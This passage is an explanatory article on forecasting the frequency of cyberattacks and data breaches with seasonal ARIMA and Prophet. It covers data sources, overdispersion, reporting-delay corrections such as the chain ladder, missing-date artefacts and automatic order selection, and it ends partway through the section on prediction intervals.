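# Forecasting how often cyberattacks happen with ARIMA and Prophet: assumptions, failures and testing on sparse incident data

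## What is being forecast, and what do incident counts look like?

Forecasting cyberattack frequency means estimating how many attacks or breaches will be recorded in a coming week, month or year, usually by extrapolating from past counts. Insurers need these estimates to price cyber policies, and security teams can use them to decide how many analysts to schedule. Two widely used methods are ARIMA and Prophet. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is a family of statistical models that predict a series from its own past values and past forecast errors. The seasonal version also uses the values and errors from one season back. Prophet is an open-source method from Facebook that fits a trend line that can bend, plus repeating seasonal curves and holiday effects.

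ARIMA and Prophet both take a series of numbers at evenly spaced dates, and nothing in either method is specific to cyberattacks. Much therefore depends on what the numbers count and how they were obtained.

### Alerts and confirmed incidents

Firewalls and intrusion detection systems raise alerts when traffic matches a suspicious pattern. A honeypot, a decoy machine that exists only to attract attackers, logs every attempt to reach it. These systems can produce thousands of records a day, most of which are not successful attacks. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, cites the security company Check Point's figure of 2,550 attempted attacks a week on the average organisation in October 2026, and also cites a security executive who cautioned that many were automated scans for weaknesses.

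Confirmed incidents are far rarer. Bakdash, Hutchinson and colleagues (2018), in *Malware in the future*, studied 9,302 malware infections that analysts had verified over 366 weeks at a service protecting US defence networks, or about 25 a week across all the client organisations. Landauer, Skopik and colleagues (2024), in *A review of time-series analysis for cyber security analytics*, found published work ranging from detection systems that use short-term, low-level events to long-term forecasts of attack cases.

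From here on, "counts" means the numbers of confirmed incidents and disclosed breaches. These counts range from a few hundred a month for a whole country to a few a month, or fewer, for one industry or one kind of attack.

### Where the lists of incidents come from

Researchers mostly start from a handful of public datasets. One is the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), which describes each incident in VERIS, a standard vocabulary for recording who did what to which system. The telecommunications company Verizon launched it with about 1,200 incidents from the US health department, state attorneys general, media reports and press releases. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) reports that the database has since grown to more than 10,000 records, about 3,000 of them rated medium or high for accuracy.

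Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit, collects the breach notifications that organisations file with state agencies and the federal health department, and groups filings about the same breach into one event. The health department also keeps its own list, because the law requires it to post every reported breach of unsecured health information that affects 500 or more people (HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Cases Currently Under Investigation*). Hackmageddon, which Passeri has compiled since 2011, covers attacks worldwide (*Information Security Timelines & Statistics*). It recorded 438 incidents for October 2026, compared with 108 for the first half of August (*1–15 August 2026 Cyber Attacks Timeline*, 2026). Its daily rate nearly doubled in about two months, but it is impossible to tell from the totals alone whether the attacks or the data collection changed.

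National totals give a forecaster many events to work with. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) lists 1,969 events in the first half of 2026, about 330 a month. But few people need a forecast that covers the whole country and every kind of breach, and narrower categories have far fewer events. The same six months had 56 events in retail, about nine a month, and 23 breaches by insiders, fewer than four a month. A monthly count of insider breaches in retail alone would be zero in most months.

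### From a list to a series

To turn a list into a series, an analyst decides which entries count as incidents, settles on a date for each, chooses a period such as a month, and counts the incidents in each period. The number for one period is the incident count. Suppose a list has incidents on 3 January, 20 January and 9 April. The monthly series from January to May is then 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. An incident list has no row for a month in which nothing happened, so software that only tallies the rows returns January and April and omits the zeros for the other months.

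It can be hard to decide which entries to count. Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which data actually reached someone who should not have it. VCDB has a field that separates confirmed incidents from suspected ones, near misses and false positives, and an analyst has to choose which to keep.

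Such choices can greatly change a count of healthcare breaches. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives 663 breaches in 2024 that affected at least 500 people, and 74,299 smaller ones. Hacking or similar IT incidents made up 534 of the large breaches but only 885 of the small ones. Nearly all the other small breaches involved unauthorised access or disclosure, such as test results sent to the wrong patient. "Healthcare breaches in 2024" can therefore mean about 75,000 events, 1,419 if only hacking counts, or 534 if only large hacks do. The count also depends on how breaches are dated. The office received 742 reports of large breaches during 2024 but assigns only 663 to that year, because some reports concerned breaches from earlier years. The designers of VERIS recommend dating an incident by the first compromise,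 according to *When to Invest in Security* (2017), whereas Privacy Rights Clearinghouse uses the date of the first report. The University of Maryland's database of cyber events stores both dates, so analysts can choose between them.

Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. An attack on one supplier can reach dozens of its customers, and whoever compiles the series must decide whether to count it as one incident or dozens. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, counts 211 cyber operations against European Union countries in 2024 and 179 in 2025, a fall of 15%, but the number of targets those operations hit rose from 357 to 388.

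Two American organisations that count broadly the same thing report opposite trends, so the direction of a model's trend depends on which series it is fitted to. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's count of events fell by 10%, from 2,184 in the first half of 2025 to 1,969 in the first half of 2026. Identity Theft Resource Center's count of compromises rose by 4% over the same period. Insurance Journal (2025) reported the centre's figure for the first half of 2025 as 1,732, and *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) gives 1,803 for the first half of 2026, on course for a record year. Differences in sources and grouping, or late filings, could explain the disagreement.

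### The number of breaches and the number of records

Headlines about data breaches often give the number of people or records exposed, which is much more erratic than the number of breaches. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse puts the exposures in the first half of 2026 at 343 million. Nearly 80% of them come from the April attack on Canvas, a learning platform used by schools and universities, and the total without that attack is roughly 68 million.

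The Canvas figure of 275 million is the attackers' claim. It entered the record through one listing in Wisconsin, and nobody has verified it. The fifteen filings on the breach confirm about 18,400 people. Exposures for the half-year differ by a factor of five depending on which number the analyst uses, but the number of breach events is 1,969 in both cases.

The reported size of a breach can also change later. The health department's list once put the 2024 breach at Change Healthcare, a claims processor, at 100 million people; the figure later rose to about 192 million. Many other breaches have no recorded size. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) started with 84,631 reports from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data for 2008 to 2021 and merged those about the same event, which left 38,424 breaches. Of these, 15,732 (41%) had a record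 count of zero. Forecasts of frequency avoid most of these problems because each breach adds one to the count, whatever its size.

### How much counts vary by chance

If the underlying danger never changed, monthly counts would still go up and down. The Poisson distribution describes by how much, for events that happen independently of each other at a constant rate. With an average of μ events per period, the probability of exactly k events is

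P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, also equals μ. A series that averages 16 incidents a month therefore has a standard deviation of 4, and chance alone can easily produce a month with 10 or 22 incidents.

Recorded attacks usually vary more than this. Statisticians call a variance larger than the mean overdispersion, and the common way to allow for it is the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, θ:

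variance = μ + μ²/θ

The formula follows if each period has its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution over positive numbers) with mean μ and variance μ²/θ. The variance of the count is then the Poisson variance, μ, plus the variance of the rate, μ²/θ. When θ is small, the rate varies widely between periods. As θ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the distribution of the count approaches a Poisson distribution.

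Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, studied the 623 hacking breaches in the United States that exposed more than 10,000 records each between January 2005 and September 2017. They counted the breaches in six-month blocks and fitted a negative binomial distribution whose mean could grow over time. It described the counts well, with θ at about 15. The variance rose from twice the mean at the start to 3.5 times the mean at the end, as expected, since the ratio of variance to mean is 1 + μ/θ and the mean, μ, was growing. A Poisson distribution with the same kind of growth fitted significantly worse.

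There were only 88 breaches of more than a million records, and for these the test did not reject the Poisson distribution (p = 0.15). That does not show that the largest breaches arrive at a steady rate. The estimate of θ was lower, at 4.6, which points away from a Poisson distribution, but its standard error was 3.3. With so few events it is hard to distinguish the two distributions, and forecasters of rare incidents often have this problem.

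Daily counts also fit a negative binomial distribution closely. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, used 2,253 breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data. Most days had no breach and few had more than two, and the Poisson distribution fit these counts very poorly (p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰). The researchers suggest that different attackers and kinds of organisation produce breaches at different rates. They also suggest that companies may cluster their announcements on Fridays or before holidays to limit press attention, which is a reporting effect unrelated to attackers.

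The most extreme ratio comes from Bakdash and colleagues, whose weekly counts of verified malware infections had a variance 15.29 times their mean. Growth probably explains part of this, since the service took on more customers over the years and the yearly number of infections rose with them. A series that rises substantially over time has a large overall variance even if each week's count stays close to the average for its period. Wheatley and co-authors measured the spread around a moving mean, so the two ratios are not comparable.

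### How the choice of period changes the zeros

A series is sparse if many of its periods have counts at or near zero. How sparse it looks depends on the length of the period. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of an empty period is e^(−μ), where μ is the mean count per period and grows in proportion to the period's length. The table gives this probability for an invented series that averages 0.5 incidents a month over ten years. The last column instead uses a negative binomial with θ = 1 for each month and treats the months as independent.

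| Period | Periods in ten years | Mean count | Empty periods, Poisson | Empty periods, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 120 | 0.5 | 61% | 67% |
| Quarter | 40 | 1.5 | 22% | 30% |
| Year | 10 | 6 | 0.25% | 0.8% |

This rate is realistic. The 88 largest hacking breaches in Wheatley and colleagues' data average 0.58 a month, but their fitted curve rises from about 0.13 a month in 2005 to about 1.5 a month in 2017. If monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, about 88% of months would have no such breaches at the beginning and 22% at the end, so the series is very sparse in its early years and only moderately sparse later.

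Counting incidents over longer periods removes zeros but leaves fewer data points. Ten yearly totals are very few to estimate anything from, and they can't show seasonal patterns within the year. Grouping can also change the apparent trend. When Edwards and colleagues plotted average breach size by year, it seemed to have risen since 2013, but the rise was not at all obvious when plotted by quarter or by month.

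No formula gives the right counting period, and forecasters often choose one for practical reasons. Bakdash and colleagues used weekly counts because the military would not release anything finer, and because weekly counts still gave them many data points, few of them zero. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (2026), a study of how often observers report activity around individual software flaws, also found that forecasts were steadier with weekly totals. Yearly or quarterly counts are enough for setting a yearly budget, but not for drawing up next month's rota.

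### Terms for describing a series

A trend is a lasting rise or fall in the average level of a series. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, such as a dip every December. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. When it is positive, busy months tend to follow busy months. The horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95%.

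Overdispersion widens that interval. Suppose a series has a known mean of 10 incidents a month. If the counts are Poisson, a 95% interval for next month runs from 4 to 17. If they are negative binomial with θ = 5, it runs from 2 to 23, and a security team that had planned for at most 17 incidents would be short of staff in nearly one month out of ten.

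## How does the way incidents are recorded distort the counts?

Suppose that organisations suffer λ incidents in a typical month, and that a share r of them has reached the dataset by the day an analyst downloads it. Then

expected recorded count = λ · r

ARIMA and Prophet forecast from recorded counts, which are the number of attacks multiplied by the share that gets recorded. The models can't separate the two, so if the share falls, the forecast falls just as it would if attacks had become rarer. If the share is low but constant, the counts are too small, but their percentage growth is correct.

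For some purposes, the recorded count is the right quantity to forecast. A regulator deciding how many staff to hire needs to know how many notices will arrive, regardless of how many attacks occurred. Insurers and security teams mostly care about λ, so for them a change in r is an error in the data.

### Reporting delay

A breach enters a dataset only after someone has discovered, reported and recorded it. Hackers took data on 57 million people from Uber in October 2016, and the public learned of it in November 2017. Until then, any series that dates breaches by when they happened was missing this one from its October 2016 count.

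Wheatley and colleagues measured the delay from breach to database entry in an open database that recorded submission dates. Of the 214 breaches at US businesses added in the second half of 2012, half were added within 49 days of the breach, three-quarters within 155 days and 90% within 570 days.

Delays like these lower the counts for the latest periods. In the researchers' main dataset, the number of breaches of more than 50,000 records had shown no trend for years, then fell to about 80% of the historical average in the two most recent years. They judged the drop probably spurious, since the delays could account for it. On 1 May 2019, they still expected the count for the second half of 2018 to grow by 20%.

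Both methods carry such a drop into their forecasts, because ARIMA starts from the latest values and Prophet fits the end of its trend line partly to them.

### Correcting for delay with a run-off triangle

Insurers have long had the same problem with claims that are "incurred but not reported", meaning the accident has happened but nobody has filed the claim yet. Their standard tool is the run-off triangle, a table with one row for each month of occurrence and one column for each length of delay. The triangle below uses invented numbers to show how many incidents from each month the dataset contained after each delay, as of the end of April.

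| Month of incident | By the end of that month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| February | 24 | 42 | 54 | |
| March | 16 | 28 | | |
| April | 20 | | | |

An analyst who downloads the data at the end of April gets the last number in each row (50, 54, 28 and 20), so incidents appear to have fallen sharply.

The usual way to fill in the empty cells is the chain ladder method, which works out how much the counts typically grow from one column to the next. January, February and March together had 60 incidents at month end and 105 a month later, so the first growth factor is 105/60 = 1.75. January and February give the second factor, 99/77 ≈ 1.29, and January alone gives the third, 50/45 ≈ 1.11. The three factors multiply to 2.5, which means that 40% of a month's incidents are in the dataset by month end and that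 April's total will be about 50 rather than 20. The last two factors raise March's 28 to 40, and the third raises February's 54 to 60. The corrected series is 50, 60, 40, 50, which no longer shows a collapse.

This assumes that January is complete after three months. Real data would need many more columns, given how long the slowest reports take.

The corrected numbers are also less certain than they look. If each of 50 incidents has a 40% chance of being in the dataset by month end, independently of the others, the number recorded has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 3.5. Dividing by 0.4 raises this to 8.7, so April's estimate of 50 has a margin of about 17 either way, or two standard deviations. An ordinary ARIMA or Prophet fit treats the 50 as an exact observation. A crude but safe alternative is to drop the most recent months and forecast from the earlier ones.

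Multiplying a recorded count of zero by 2.5 still gives zero, even if incidents happened that month. If there were three, and each had a 40% chance of being in the dataset by month end, there is a 22% chance (0.6³) that none of them is. For a sparse series, it is better to leave the recorded count unchanged and set the model's expected count for the latest month to 0.4λ, where λ is the expected number of incidents per month. A zero in that month is then only weak evidence that λ has fallen.

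### When the delays themselves change

The chain ladder also assumes that reporting is as fast now as it used to be. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, checked this for eight US states whose attorneys general publish both the date of each breach and the date of its notice. The breaches happened between 2012 and 2021. The researchers' starting point was the model

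E[C_ij] = α_i · β_j

where C_ij is the number of breaches from quarter i that organisations reported in the j-th quarter, counting the quarter of the breach as the first. α_i reflects how many breaches happened in quarter i, and β_j reflects how reports spread out over time. With one set of β values for all quarters and the same degree of overdispersion throughout, the estimates are identical to the chain ladder's. The researchers then let the β values change over the years.

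Organisations became much slower to report breaches. In 2017, on average across the states, they reported more than 30% of breaches in the quarter they happened. In 2021, they reported less than 15% that quickly. For breaches affecting fewer than 250 Indiana residents, 80% of the reports came in within two quarters up to 2017, but this took four quarters by mid-2021. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, also found longer delays in 2,123 notices to California's attorney general. The median time from breach to notice rose from 54.5 days in 2012 to 146 days in 2020.

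When reporting slows, a correction based on old delays can leave much of the false decline in place. For example, if 100 breaches happen every quarter but the share reported in the same quarter drops from 30% to 15%, the latest quarter will have 15 recorded breaches. An analyst who still divides by 0.30 will estimate 50 and wrongly conclude that breaches have halved.

In the eight-state data, the recorded counts fell after 2020, but they rose markedly in every state and size group once Avanzi and colleagues added their estimates of the breaches not yet reported. The evidence is weaker for the last few quarters than for 2020. A newly finished quarter has only one entry in the triangle, and a low entry could mean slower reporting or fewer breaches. The model extends the trend in delays from earlier quarters to separate the two, so if reporting had stopped getting slower in late 2021, the estimates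 for that period would be too high.

Reporting delays can also jump for a single quarter. Small breaches in Montana from the first quarter of 2020 took an average of 3.4 quarters to report, compared with the 2.6 implied by the trend. For several groups of breaches, the researchers gave that quarter no weight when they fitted the delay pattern.

An analyst can avoid most of this by counting breaches by the date of the notice. Past counts then hardly change once the dataset's compilers have added new entries. But the series now reflects when organisations and offices did their paperwork. Indiana's attorney general received 24% fewer notices of small breaches in the last quarter of 2017 than the model implied, and 31% more in the next quarter. Maine had a shortfall of 29% at the end of 2018, then an excess of 41%. If notices slipped from one quarter into the next, an ARIMA model could still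 treat the pattern as a real tendency for busy quarters to follow quiet ones.

Whichever date the analyst uses, a fair test of past forecasts needs the counts as they stood at the time.

### Incidents with no month

Missing dates can create a false seasonal pattern. In *Exploratory Analysis of Cyberattack Patterns on E-commerce Platforms Using Statistical Methods*, a master's dissertation at York St John University, Adeniya (2025) selected 1,866 incidents related to e-commerce from VCDB and counted them by calendar month. January had 772 incidents, while every other month had between 79 and 116. Adeniya suggests several explanations, including reporting backlogs and coordinated campaigns around the start of the year.

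The way dates are stored is the likelier explanation for the January peak. VERIS, the vocabulary that VCDB uses, requires the year of an incident but not the month or day. Pandas, the Python library that Adeniya used, converts the text "2015" to 1 January 2015, so incidents for which only the year is known would all be counted in January. The other eleven months average 99 incidents, so about 670 of the 1,866, or 36%, would need to have only a year recorded to account for the peak. A reporting backlog explains the peak less well, because the VERIS date is meant to be when the incident first occurred.

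This is not confirmed. Adeniya's dissertation describes replacing missing months with the value −1, which should have put undated incidents in a separate group. But all 1,094 incidents outside January fall in the other eleven months, so the counts include no such group. Perhaps an earlier step had already filled the gaps with January. Anyone with the raw VCDB files could check how many of the January incidents have a month recorded.

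A seasonal model fitted to these counts would forecast nearly eight times as many incidents for January as for an ordinary month. Testing it on later years from the same dataset wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same data-entry convention would assign undated incidents to January in those years too, making the forecast look accurate.

Dropping the undated records removes the false seasonal pattern, but it also lowers the level of the series and, if the share of undated records varies from year to year, distorts the trend. When the year is known, the analyst can instead spread each year's undated incidents over its months in proportion to the dated ones, which preserves the yearly total. A yearly forecast doesn't need this step because it uses only the yearly totals.

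A missing breach date can be estimated from the date of the notice. About 11% of the California notices in Xu and Nguyen's data have no breach date. To fill such gaps in the notices up to 2018, they used the 910 with complete dates to model how the time to discover a breach and the time to report it vary together. They then simulated 5,000 values for each gap and used the average.

Using the average delay suited a study of delays, but it is a poor choice for counting incidents by month. The study's 203 notices with no breach date would all get nearly the same delay, when real delays run from days to years. Drawing a random delay for each notice keeps that spread, and repeating the count several times shows how much the monthly totals depend on the guessed delays.

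### New laws and changes in who collects the data

When Australia made breach notification compulsory, notifications rose by 712% compared with the last year of the voluntary scheme, according to figures that Avanzi and colleagues cite. Attacks on Australian organisations are very unlikely to have multiplied by eight in a year, so most of the increase probably came from the new reporting duty. Most legal changes have smaller effects that are harder to spot. California has required notice to its attorney general since January 2012 for breaches that affect more than 500 residents, and Washington State followed in July 2015. When another state adopts such a rule, a national dataset that draws on the states' lists gains a source. California's attorney general alone supplied almost 10% of the breaches in the archived Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data for 2005 to 2018.

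A new source can also change which breaches get into the series. Adding Indiana to a national series mostly adds small breaches, because the state requires notice of any breach that affects its residents. Only 7% of the breaches on its list affect more than 500 Indiana residents, compared with 90% in Washington, where the threshold for notice is 500.

Coverage can also shrink. The Clearinghouse's archived data contained few breaches reported after 2018 and none after 2019, and earlier researchers had concluded that it was reliable only until 2017. A model fitted to the full archive would have forecast that breaches were disappearing. Records can also be missing from the start of a list. North Dakota's notification rule took effect in April 2015, but the earliest report in its database is from January 2019. A monthly series would show zeros for the months between, which should be marked as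 unknown.

All of these changes produce level shifts, lasting jumps in the average count. If the date of the change is known, the analyst can add a variable L_t that is 0 before it and 1 afterwards:

log μ_t = a + b·t + c·L_t

Here μ_t is the expected count in month t, b is the growth rate and e^c is the factor by which the new rule multiplied the count. ARIMA and Prophet both accept extra variables of this kind. Estimating c requires a reasonable number of months of data on each side of the change, and the estimate includes the effect of anything else that happened at the same time. If a wave of ransomware starts in the month a law takes effect, a forecaster can't separate the two effects using the counts alone.

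Avanzi and colleagues took the simpler approach of discarding the earlier data. For each state, they kept only breaches that happened after notice to the attorney general became mandatory and after the published list began. This makes the counts consistent but sometimes leaves very few of them. North Dakota, for example, had only twelve quarters of data left.

### Incidents that never reach the dataset

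Late reports arrive eventually, but many incidents never appear because nobody notices them or no law requires the victim to disclose them. These missing incidents lower the counts and also make the series harder to forecast. Even a constant 5% sample would not show the same ups and downs on a smaller scale.

Suppose that the true count X_t has mean μ, variance σ² and autocorrelation ρ_X, and that each incident has the same chance p of being recorded, independently of the others. The recorded count Y_t then has variance p²σ² + p(1−p)μ. The first part is the real variation, scaled down. The second is noise from the luck of which incidents happen to get recorded, and it has no memory from one month to the next. The autocorrelation of the recorded series is therefore

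ρ_Y = ρ_X · pσ² / (pσ² + (1−p)μ)

which shrinks as p falls. For an invented series with a mean of 100 incidents a month, a variance of 400 and an autocorrelation of 0.6, recording 5% of the incidents leaves an autocorrelation of 0.10. With five years of monthly data, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is about 0.13, so an analyst couldn't distinguish 0.10 from zero. ARIMA would have almost nothing to work with, even though the attacks themselves were quite predictable.

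Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) tested the effect on real data in *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*. They used a year of daily counts of unwanted and malicious emails from each of two organisations. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California averaged 2,233 of these emails a day, and an anonymous technology company, which the researchers call Armstrong, averaged 184.

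They thinned the counts in two ways. First, they deleted emails at random, repeating this 50 times for each deletion rate. Second, they imitated real security filters. At the institute, they removed whole categories of email, starting with marketing, the most common, until only emails that carried viruses were left. At Armstrong, they added up the four risk scores that the company's filter gave each email and removed emails whose total was above a threshold, which they lowered step by step.

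At each stage, the researchers forecast the next day's count with ARIMA and with a small neural network. They trained both models on the first month, then retrained them every week on all the data up to that point. They rescaled each series to a standard deviation of 1 before measuring the errors, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

Both models' forecasts got worse for both organisations as more emails were removed. The neural network beat ARIMA at every rate of random deletion. Errors rose faster under the realistic filters. When these filters left few emails, the two models did about equally badly, so the neural network's greater flexibility evidently couldn't make up for the missing data.

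The formula doesn't explain why the institute's ARIMA forecasts abruptly got worse when around 40% of the emails remained. Given that series' mean and its standard deviation of 1,733, keeping 40% of the emails at random should preserve more than 99% of the autocorrelation. Something else must have caused the sudden deterioration, perhaps the automatic choice of ARIMA model.

The realistic filters also only approximate successful attacks. The institute's security system caught the virus-carrying emails, so they are attempts of a rare and dangerous kind. Their numbers may follow a different pattern from marketing mail for reasons unrelated to missing data. Both series are daily and cover a single year. The study supports the general point that heavily filtered counts are harder to forecast, but it doesn't measure how much predictability a monthly series of breaches loses.

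Tavabi and colleagues also tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by giving the neural network the unfiltered series, or a forecast of it, as an extra input. This helped most when the extra series was only slightly less filtered than the target. A company that logs its blocked attacks could try the same, but public breach lists have no unfiltered version.

Dividing the recorded counts by p would restore the right average but leave the autocorrelation unchanged, so the invented series above would stay at 0.10. It also requires knowing p, which can't be worked out from the counts alone. Wheatley and colleagues suggest representative surveys as a way to deal with incomplete reporting, and cite one that estimated that 28% of firms had a breach of fewer than 100,000 records in 2018. Repeating the same survey every year with the same questions, and comparing the results with the recorded counts,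 would at least show whether p was drifting.

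## How is a seasonal ARIMA model fitted to incident counts, and what does it assume?

To fit an ARIMA model, an analyst, or more often software, chooses how many past counts and past forecast errors to include, then estimates a weight for each. The method assumes the series is complete, so any correction for late reports or missing dates has to come before fitting.

### The three basic parts

An autoregressive term carries part of last month's distance from the average into this month:

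y_t − μ = φ(y_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t

Here y_t is the incident count in month t and μ is its long-run mean. The weight φ lies between −1 and 1, and the error ε_t is the part of the count that the rest of the formula doesn't predict. This is a regression of each count on the one before it, as the textbook chapter *ARIMA models* explains. Statisticians call a model with only this term an AR(1).

In an invented series with a mean of 2 incidents a month and φ = 0.4, last month had 7 incidents, 5 above the mean. The forecast for next month is 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.0. For the month after that, the model uses the forecast of 4.0 in place of the unknown count, which gives 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, and the third forecast is 2.3. Each forecast keeps 40% of the previous distance from the mean, so the effect of the bad month is nearly gone after three months.

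A moving-average term uses last month's forecast error instead of last month's count:

y_t = μ + ε_t + θε_{t−1}

If the mean is 10, θ is 0.5 and last month's count was 16 against a forecast of 10, the error was 6 and the next forecast is 13 (10 + 0.5 × 6). The forecast for the month after that is 10 again, because an error affects only one later month. When θ is negative, a surprisingly low count raises the next forecast. This suits series in which paperwork is delayed from one period to the next, as apparently happened in Indiana at the end of 2017.

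Both terms assume that the counts keep returning to a fixed mean. If the level drifts, the analyst can fit the model to the month-to-month changes instead, a step called differencing. For example, counts of 12, 15, 13 and 20 would become changes of 3, −2 and 7. The model then forecasts the next change and adds it to the last count. The "integrated" in ARIMA's name refers to this addition.

Differencing a series that doesn't need it makes forecasts worse. If monthly counts vary independently around a fixed mean with variance σ², each month-to-month change contains the noise of both months, so its variance is 2σ².

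The shorthand ARIMA(p,d,q) describes a model with p autoregressive terms and q moving-average terms, fitted after d rounds of differencing.

### The seasonal parts and the full equation

Seasonal ARIMA adds the same three parts at a distance of one season, which is 12 periods for monthly data. With one term of each kind, the model is

(1−φB)(1−ΦB¹²)(1−B)^d(1−B¹²)^D y_t = c + (1+θB)(1+ΘB¹²)ε_t

| Symbol | Meaning |
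|---|---|
| B | Backshift operator: B·y_t is last month's count, y_{t−1}, and B¹²·y_t is the count for the same month last year, y_{t−12} |
| φ, Φ | Autoregressive weights on last month and on the same month last year |
| θ, Θ | Moving-average weights on the errors of those two months |
| d, D | How many times to take the change from last month, and from the same month last year |
| c | A constant |
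| ε_t | The error in month t, with mean zero and variance σ² |

The full notation is ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)₁₂, where P, D and Q are the seasonal versions of p, d and q. A model with two autoregressive terms has (1−φ₁B−φ₂B²) in place of (1−φB), and so on.

The brackets multiply out as in ordinary algebra. With d = D = 1, the differenced series is y_t − y_{t−1} − y_{t−12} + y_{t−13}. For March, that is this year's change from February to March minus last year's. Course notes from Florida State University show that the order of differencing doesn't affect the result.

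When the two autoregressive brackets are combined, the φ term applies only to the part of last month's count that the seasonal term left unexplained. Suppose a monthly series has a mean of 10, φ = 0.4 and Φ = 0.5, with no differencing or moving-average terms. Last year had 18 incidents in February and 20 in March, and this February had 15. Based on last year's counts alone, the forecasts would be 14 for this February (10 + 0.5 × 8) and 15 for this March (10 + 0.5 × 10). February's actual count was 1 above its forecast, so the forecast for March becomes 15 + 0.4 × 1 = 15.4.

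The effect of the constant c depends on the differencing. Without differencing, c sets the long-run mean, which the textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* gives as c/((1−φ)(1−Φ)). In the AR(1) example above, c is 1.2 and the mean is 2. After one round of differencing, c produces a steady rise or fall throughout the forecast.

### How software chooses the orders

Most analysts let an algorithm choose p, d, q, P, D and Q. The standard one, from Hyndman and Khandakar's *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (2008), is available as the auto.arima function in the R package forecast.

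The algorithm settles the differencing before anything else. For D, the original version used the Canova–Hansen test, which checks whether the seasonal pattern changes over time enough to justify a seasonal difference. The package has since replaced it with a measure of seasonal strength, according to CRAN's *forecast 9.0.2*, the package's change log. The software splits the series into a trend, a seasonal part S and a remainder R, and computes

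F = max(0, 1 − Var(R)/Var(S+R))

It takes a seasonal difference if F is above 0.64, a threshold that the course page *Seasonal ARIMA* also gives. Random noise also gives an F above zero. If S is the average for each calendar month, three years of pure noise give an F of about a third, because each average uses only three values.

The algorithm chooses d with the KPSS test, which starts from the hypothesis that the series has a stable level. If the test rejects this, the algorithm differences the series and tests again until the result is not significant. Many similar tests start from the opposite hypothesis, that the series drifts like a random walk. Hyndman and Khandakar avoid these because they lead to more differencing, which can harm forecasts and widen prediction intervals. With the KPSS test, short series usually keep d = 0 because a few noisy counts seldom provide enough evidence to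 reject a stable level.

The two kinds of test can contradict each other on real attack data. In *Cyber Attacks Against Enterprise Networks*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) analysed the 366 weeks of malware infections that Bakdash and colleagues had studied. The KPSS test rejected a stable level, and the Phillips–Perron test rejected a random walk, both with p-values below 0.01. Steady growth in the number of protected networks might explain both results, since a series that rises along a straight line has no stable level and is not a random walk.

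With d and D settled, the algorithm looks for the values of p, q, P and Q that minimise Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = −2 log(L) + 2(p + q + P + Q + k)

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed series is under the fitted model, and k is 1 if the model has a constant and 0 otherwise. A larger model always fits the past at least as well as a smaller one, so the second part adds a penalty of 2 for every extra parameter.

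The 2008 method used the AIC, but the package later switched to the AICc, which adds a penalty that is larger for shorter series. For a model with a constant and one term each of AR, MA, seasonal AR and seasonal MA, the extra penalty is 4.9 with 24 months of data and 0.7 with 120. For an AR(1) with a constant, it is only 1.2 and 0.2. The AICc therefore strongly favours small models when there are only two years of data.

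Trying every combination would be slow. Even with p and q limited to 3 and P and Q to 1, there are 480 models once the different levels of differencing are included. The algorithm instead fits four starting models, the smallest with no terms and the largest with two ordinary terms and one seasonal term of each type. It keeps the best and tries up to seventeen close variations, such as one more autoregressive term or no constant. If a variation scores better, the search continues from there. It stops when no variation improves the score, so it can miss a better model further away. *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (Goyal, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) instead used a grid search on AIC, fitting every combination within a chosen range.

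The analyst should then check the residuals, the errors that the fitted model made on past data. If they are still autocorrelated, the model has missed something predictable. The usual check is the Ljung–Box test, which the algorithm itself doesn't include. It combines the first m autocorrelations of the residuals, r₁ to r_m, into

Q = n(n+2) · Σ r_k²/(n−k)

where n is the number of residuals and the sum runs from k = 1 to m. A large Q is evidence of leftover autocorrelation. Sun and colleagues got a p-value of 0.09 for their model of the weekly counts and concluded that it fitted accurately. That is generous, since 0.09 only narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. On a short series the test is even less reassuring, because it has little power to find autocorrelation that is really there.

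An analyst can learn little about attackers from the model's orders. *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (freerangestats.info, 2015) found in simulations that automatic selection recovered the process that generated the data less than half the time, even when that process was simple. For complicated processes, the success rate was close to zero, even with long series. An analyst who gets an ARIMA(2,0,1) for monthly ransomware counts shouldn't conclude that each month's count depends directly on the counts from the previous two months.

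### From the fitted model to forecasts and intervals

To forecast, the software sets future errors to zero and uses earlier forecasts wherever the equation needs a count that doesn't exist yet, as in the AR(1) example. The usual 95% prediction interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error. For an AR(1), the variance of that error h months ahead is

σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^{2(h−1)})

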